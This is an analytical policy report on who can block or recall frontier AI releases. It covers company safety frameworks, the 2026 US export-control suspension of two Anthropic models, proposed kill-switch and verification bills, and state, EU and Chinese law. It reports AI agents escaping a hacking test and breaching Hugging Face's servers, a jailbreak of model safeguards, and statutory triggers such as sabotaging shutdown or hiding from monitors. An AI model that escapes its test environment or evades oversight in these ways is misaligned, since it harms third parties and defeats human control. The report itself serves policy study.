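The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements after a rival's release, but only if overall risk does not meaningfully increase. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

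The argument for the clause is that a safeguard does little good if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. It still hinders legitimate researchers whose requests it blocks, while criminals switch to the rival's model. The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival also stops two companies from using such clauses to repeatedly weaken their safeguards in response to each other, because the company with the weaker safeguards can't invoke the clause.

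But the clause lets the least careful developer set the minimum standard for everyone else. It also lets small increases in risk add up. Suppose a rival's release creates a 10% chance of a catastrophic attack each year, and every other company that relaxes its safeguards adds half a percentage point. Each could say that its own change was not meaningful, but ten of them would raise the risk to 15%. The clause also makes more sense for misuse than for a model that acts on its own, because OpenAI's agents would still endanger its customers if they escaped, even if a rival's agents were already escaping.

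The public announcement is the best part of the clause, but OpenAI could take a rival's model into account without announcing it. The Safety Advisory Group already considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. A reviewer who wants to know whether competition affected a decision should therefore ask for the group's reasoning and also check whether OpenAI formally used the clause.

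### The companies' case for deciding

AI companies know their models best. Their engineers built the tests and can tell whether an odd result is real or caused by a broken tool, while the outside team at OpenAI had six days to understand an incident involving hundreds of agents. That is a good reason for the company to prepare the evidence, but a weaker reason for it to be the only judge, since outsiders know less partly because the company limits what they see.

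Companies can also act faster than a regulator or a board, which matters when an agent has escaped. This is a reason to give them the power to stop a model, but releasing one is rarely so urgent. A company could let any one of several people halt a model but require all of them to agree before releasing it.

The companies' best evidence is the restraint they have already shown at their own expense. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, delayed its next training run and adopted the 14-day wait. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and paused much of its training in August. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI said it would not pass the cost of its extra monitoring directly to customers, which should reduce its margins.

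These decisions cost the companies money and slowed them down, so they are good evidence that executives will sometimes choose safety over speed. They are weaker evidence about the committees and trusts, because executives who choose to wait can usually reverse that choice. Several of OpenAI's pauses came after its models had already got out.

### How to recognise a real veto

Outsiders can judge whether a body is able to stop a release partly by checking whether it has ever done so. OpenAI's committee has delayed models at least twice, which is better evidence of that power than a record of never disagreeing with management. But delays are easier to accept than refusals, so it also matters whether the company fixed something during the delay or released the model unchanged a week later. A body that has never refused a release may have seen only safe models, but a long record of approvals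 during a year like 2026 would need explaining.

It also matters whether people can lose their positions for refusing a release. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. The dispute was not about a particular release, but it showed that directors with full legal authority could lose to a chief executive whom employees and investors supported. Kolter's position depends on a nonprofit board whose other members, at least until September, all had duties to the company as well. A fixed term, with removal only for misconduct and with outside notice, would make it safer to refuse a release.

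A veto also does more good if people outside the company learn when someone uses it. The public found out about the committee's two delays because Kolter had to answer questions in a lawsuit. OpenAI could instead publish each refusal after a set period, with the reason and what changed before the committee agreed. Transluce's pilot is due to end in January, when the committee should receive its findings on at least one model that the public can't examine. If the committee then orders OpenAI to change or stop using that model, Transluce's published terms don't require anyone to disclose the order.

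## What governments can block, delay or recall

In April 2026 no American regulator had clear power to stop Anthropic from releasing Mythos Preview. Two months later the Commerce Department used a law written for exports to force the company to withdraw two newer models on the day it received the order. Governments can sometimes stop a model, but few have a settled procedure for doing so, and most of their powers apply only once a company offers the model to customers.

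### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspension

Until June 2026, the US government's main role was to test models that developers volunteered. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, ran these tests. It could warn of a danger but could not block a release. Its budget was about $15 million, according to *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026).

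On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would fall outside the scheme. The order does not mention CAISI by name, and it states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

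The Commerce Department acted ten days later, before the scheme existed. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It responded the same day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Anthropic, 2026). Americans could legally have kept their access, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, saying it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

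The government was worried about a jailbreak after another American company told senior officials that researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and access its full hacking abilities. The Wall Street Journal, which Sexton cites, traced the warning to Amazon's chief executive. Officials feared that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries would misuse the models.

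Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. As the company understood it, someone had asked the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and the model had found a few minor ones that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It still knew of no universal jailbreak, and it argued that a standard of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly every new release in the industry. It wanted Congress to give the government such a power, with a fair, transparent process based on technical facts.

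The legal basis was new. The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the department regularly sends such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. This one covered every foreign person. According to Mayer Brown, the letter relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence.

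Mayer Brown identified two weak points. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology changes hands. A bill in Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks that authority now. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

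The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June a second letter let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the version for the general public, remained unavailable. The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, without a formal order.

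The controls ended on 30 June, after 18 days (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, 2026). Under the terms reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

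Sexton calls this ad hoc government. Officials had not compared Fable 5 with similar models, and those who acted on the warning had not taken part in the earlier safety tests. The government did not explain what had changed by 30 June to make the model acceptable. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Department of War, which had designated it a supply chain risk in February, so some observers suspected that officials had singled the company out. Nobody has shown that they did, but without published reasons the suspicion is hard to dismiss.

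The order was poorly suited to the danger. Its terms would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 but barred a foreign engineer at Anthropic who was repairing the model's safeguards. It protected against American misuse only because Anthropic could not carry it out as written. The government can fairly answer that Congress had given it no better legal power and that a warning about unrestricted hacking tools could not wait for one. It also narrowed the order within two weeks.

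### The FRONTIER Act

Two bills introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July would give the government explicit power to stop a model. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925.

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor that the Commerce Department licenses. The requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

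The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. If such a risk were present or impending, the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or use inside the company. The suspension would also cover modified versions and, unless the order said otherwise, later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's output.

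The Secretary would start with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order would have to describe the danger and state what would end the suspension. It would expire within 45 days. A developer that asked for a hearing within ten days would get a decision within 30 days of asking, and the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison.

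These rules would improve on the June letter, but less than they appear to. The Fable 5 suspension lasted 18 days. Under the bill, a provisional order could last that long before the Secretary had to decide the developer's challenge, and until then courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. The Secretary would have to send Congress a copy within three days, but would have to publish only final orders and decisions to lift an order, so a provisional order that expired might never become public.

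The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That might not prevent another letter like the one in June, because a Commerce Secretary could argue that its purpose was to keep a product away from Chinese intelligence and that catastrophic risk was not a substantial part of the reason. A judge would then have to decide what the real reason was.

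Its largest gap, as Sexton points out, is that no verifier or official would have to decide whether a model should be released to the public. The Secretary could step in if the danger was imminent, but if the danger was uncertain, the decision would be left to the developer.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down. The companies would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

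The trigger for an order is an incident that has already happened. It could be a model's unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage, an attempt to sabotage a lawful shutdown, concealment from a monitor, or a broader loss of control. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The request would fail if the department did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could cost the company $20 million a day.

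Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI said its own models were the source of the Hugging Face breach, but the bill would probably not have covered it. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in a structured test of hacking ability. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to third parties, and one of the models involved was an unreleased research model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes both exclusions.

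A government lawyer could argue that the test was over once the agents were inside another company's servers, because the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could reply that its agents were still trying to complete the test they had been given. A court might need months to settle this, which would defeat the purpose of an emergency order.

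The dates help explain the gap. The printed text has a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's announcement, so it could not have been written with that announcement in mind. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour and a company that had to report every instance might test less. Congress could keep that protection and still cover the breach by excluding only tests whose effects stay inside the test environment. Homeland Security could extend the bill to unreleased models on its own, because the bill requires it to update by rule which companies and systems are covered, but it would have no similar power to redefine an incident.

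### Prospects in the next Congress

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. H.R. 9917 was in the House Homeland Security Committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House had sent H.R. 9925 to two committees in July. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Their chances at that point look better than they did in the summer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Lieu, who wanted his bill passed before January, will hold the fourth-ranking post among House Democrats.

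Democrats still lack the votes to pass a contested bill on their own. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. He has resisted measures that could slow the industry and has encouraged companies to police themselves, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

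The sponsors also disagree about state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from giving developers new duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. In November Trahan proposed keeping state laws that are stricter than the federal one, and Obernolte had not agreed. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their own successors.

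The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would go further, banning the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. One of the bill's criteria for superintelligence is the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation, which OpenAI's agents did in July. Unless the sponsors make clear how many of the criteria a model must meet, the ban might cover models that companies already sell.

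### The laws already on the books

California and New York have the main state laws on frontier models, which the law firm Cooley compares in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Amendments that year postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk applications but left this power in place. Since August 2023, China has regulated public chatbots and similar services through its Interim Measures for generative AI.

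| Law | Who decides | Trigger | Before or after release | Power to stop a model | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state attorney general, through the courts | A missing or false disclosure, an unreported incident, or failure to follow the company's own framework | Disclosure by the time of release; incident reports afterwards | None; fines of up to $1 million per violation | Ordinary court appeal |
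| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, with the attorney general | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | None based on danger, but a large developer may not operate in the state without filing a disclosure statement; fines of up to $3 million | State courts |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, through its AI Office | A breach of the rules or serious concern about a systemic risk | Mainly after the model reaches the EU market | Can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, backed by fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | EU courts |
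| China's Interim Measures | The Cyberspace Administration and its local offices | A public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people | Before public launch | Can withhold registration or have a service suspended | Administrative review or a court |

New York nearly gained the power to stop releases. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on condition that the legislature would change it. That version prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required annual independent audits. Amendments signed in March 2026, before the law took effect, removed both provisions. The remaining law makes companies disclose more, which helps outsiders object to a release, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to refuse one.

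The California and New York laws require large developers to give the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using models internally. But a company could begin and finish a dangerous internal deployment between two summaries. California also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, a protection New York dropped. This protection could matter a great deal for internal models, because employees may be the only people who know a model exists.

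The Commission has the broadest explicit power to recall a model, but only from the EU market. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale. The Commission could order a model withdrawn from European customers while the developer's staff in California continued to use it.

China comes closest to requiring permission, since companies register a public service with the authorities before they launch it. Much of the required testing concerns political and other prohibited content, so registration is weak evidence that a model cannot attack computers or escape from a test. The rules also do not apply to companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China, so they do not cover internal deployment, and they do not clearly cover weights that a company posts only on a foreign website.

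### California's suit against OpenAI

A state can also sue under laws that are not specific to AI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI and served a subpoena in September, the Los Angeles Times reported. He filed suit in San Francisco on 16 November. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that OpenAI's poorly secured testing was a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law.

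Bonta says the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable weaknesses. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and will keep working with the state.

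Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could reach testing inside the company, which the AI Kill Switch Act would largely not cover. It might also survive the FRONTIER Act's limits on state law, because that bill preserves general laws that do not target AI developers.

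A lawsuit is a slow remedy. The state filed this one four months after the breach, and a trial and appeals could take years. The judge who stopped the ice-minus test had a clear legal duty to enforce, but Bonta has to make the much less familiar claim that a company's way of testing software is a public nuisance. If he wins, other developers will have a good reason to secure their tests, but the ruling will concern models that OpenAI replaced long before.

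### Three ways to assign the decision

Congress could give release decisions to a licensing agency, rely on licensed private verifiers, or leave the decisions to companies and keep only an emergency power to stop a release. Food and drug regulators already work on the principle that a manufacturer should not be the only judge of its product's safety. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same principle for AI, with governments, academics and civil society helping to set thresholds and checking whether a model has crossed them.

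| | Licensing agency | Licensed private verifiers | Emergency powers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slowest before a release | Can work while the model is in development | Fast once someone raises the alarm |
| Expertise | Has classified information but must recruit scarce engineers | Can pay more but cannot easily get classified information | Depends on who raises the alarm |
| Capture by the industry | Possible if it relies on companies for methods and staff | Likely if the companies choose and pay their verifier | Possible, since the companies hold most of the evidence |
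| Political misuse | An official could refuse a licence to punish a company | Harder during the assessment, but not if an official makes the final order | High unless officials must give reasons and courts can review them |
| Internal deployment | Covered only if staff use also needs a licence | Well covered if verifiers have constant access | Covered in law by the FRONTIER Act, but officials may not know about the model |

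The strongest argument against a licensing agency is that it would be too slow. Developers release new frontier models every few months, while the FDA can take years to review a product. A legal deadline would help only if missing it did not mean automatic approval. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) found this flaw in a plan that OpenAI published in June. The plan would require CAISI to test every frontier model before release, but CAISI could not block a release. Developers could also go ahead if the tests were not finished in time, so a weaker agency would make the requirement weaker. That same month, Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed testing, much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can with an aircraft.

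The FAA also shows the risk of a regulator relying on the expertise of the companies it regulates. It delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency with $15 million a year would probably have to rely on AI companies in the same way. Sexton would give CAISI at least $100 million. Khan thinks government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry, because there are only about five frontier laboratories to assess. This argument is persuasive as long as the number of laboratories stays that small.

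Private verifiers have a conflict of interest like the one that helped cause the 2008 financial crisis, when credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities whose issuers were paying them. The FRONTIER Act would protect a licensed verifier from most lawsuits over a disaster unless someone proved wilful misconduct, so a careless verifier would mainly risk its licence. The bill does give verifiers a reason to report problems, because a verifier that had reported a problem and recommended an adequate remedy could keep its licence if the developer ignored the advice. Congress could reduce the conflict further by having the government assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers. New York will similarly charge developers for the cost of their regulator.

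Emergency powers interfere least with ordinary releases, and any system needs them because a model may become dangerous after passing every test. But they have two serious weaknesses if a government has no other powers. They come too late to prevent irreversible steps, such as publishing weights. They also depend on someone reporting the problem, and the company with the most to lose from a suspension is often the first to know about it. The June suspension began after another company gave a warning by telephone and in meetings, which is a poor substitute for routine inspection.

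Political misuse is a danger in all three designs because each must give a public official the power to refuse. The best protection is to require that official to publish reasons, apply the same test to every company and face prompt court review. An independent commission whose members serve fixed terms would be safer than a cabinet secretary, though slower.

These designs can be combined so that licensing, the slowest check, applies where a mistake would be hardest to undo. Governments could require a developer to get a licence before publishing the weights of its most capable models or giving them wide access inside the company, with verifiers supplying much of the evidence. Routine updates could go ahead without a licence, subject to an emergency power.

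### Decisions that cross borders

No government can make this decision for the whole world, but the United States came close in June with the suspension of two models. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called the US ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. Those lawmakers had no vote on the suspension, and would also have had none on the release of a model that endangered Europeans.

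Several proposals would create an international body. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect the most capable AI projects. In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a frontier model, and track the chips needed for larger runs. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI, but it can only advise.

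A World Health Organization committee reviews proposed research with live smallpox virus, and the organization's inspectors visit the two laboratories that hold the declared stocks. This arrangement works because there are only two sites and both host governments accept it. The IAEA, which has a harder job, can report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot stop a determined state. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon four years later.

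Chips are easier to lose track of than supporters of a treaty on AI suggest. Supporters argue that training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, in data centres that are hard to hide. But Lau and colleagues describe Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company accused of helping to supply China with restricted American chips. The Commerce Department investigated for months before the case passed to the Justice Department, and it placed export restrictions on the company only in November 2026. Until that month, Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A limit on computing power would also need regular tightening, because better training methods produce more capable models with the same chips.

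The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want the prohibition lifted only when there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. The statement deals more with the conditions for lifting the prohibition than with how to enforce it.

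The second condition, public support, is unusual. The committee that released the Apollo astronauts asked experts only for evidence of safety. Requiring public support gives the people who would bear the risk a say in whether to accept it, even if experts are satisfied. Neither condition is close to being met. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, although this does not necessarily mean they wanted a ban.

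The statement does not specify who would judge the consensus, how large a majority would count, or which countries' publics would have to agree. A short appeal can leave these points open, but a treaty would have to settle them. Otherwise a few dissenting scientists could keep the ban in place for ever, or a government could declare the conditions met whenever that suited it. Safety researchers may also be unable to reach a consensus about systems that nobody has built. Supporters can answer that weaker models would provide much of the evidence, and that if these could not settle the question, building the stronger ones to find out would be reckless.

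Competition is the more immediate obstacle. A country that stopped alone would lose its lead, and other countries would still create the danger. This is a good objection to a permanent ban by one country, but a much weaker one to an agreement that takes effect only when the other leading countries join. Competition also does not excuse a government from controlling releases at home. The Hugging Face breach involved an American developer and an American company's servers, so the United States could have required a safer test without any foreign rival's agreement.
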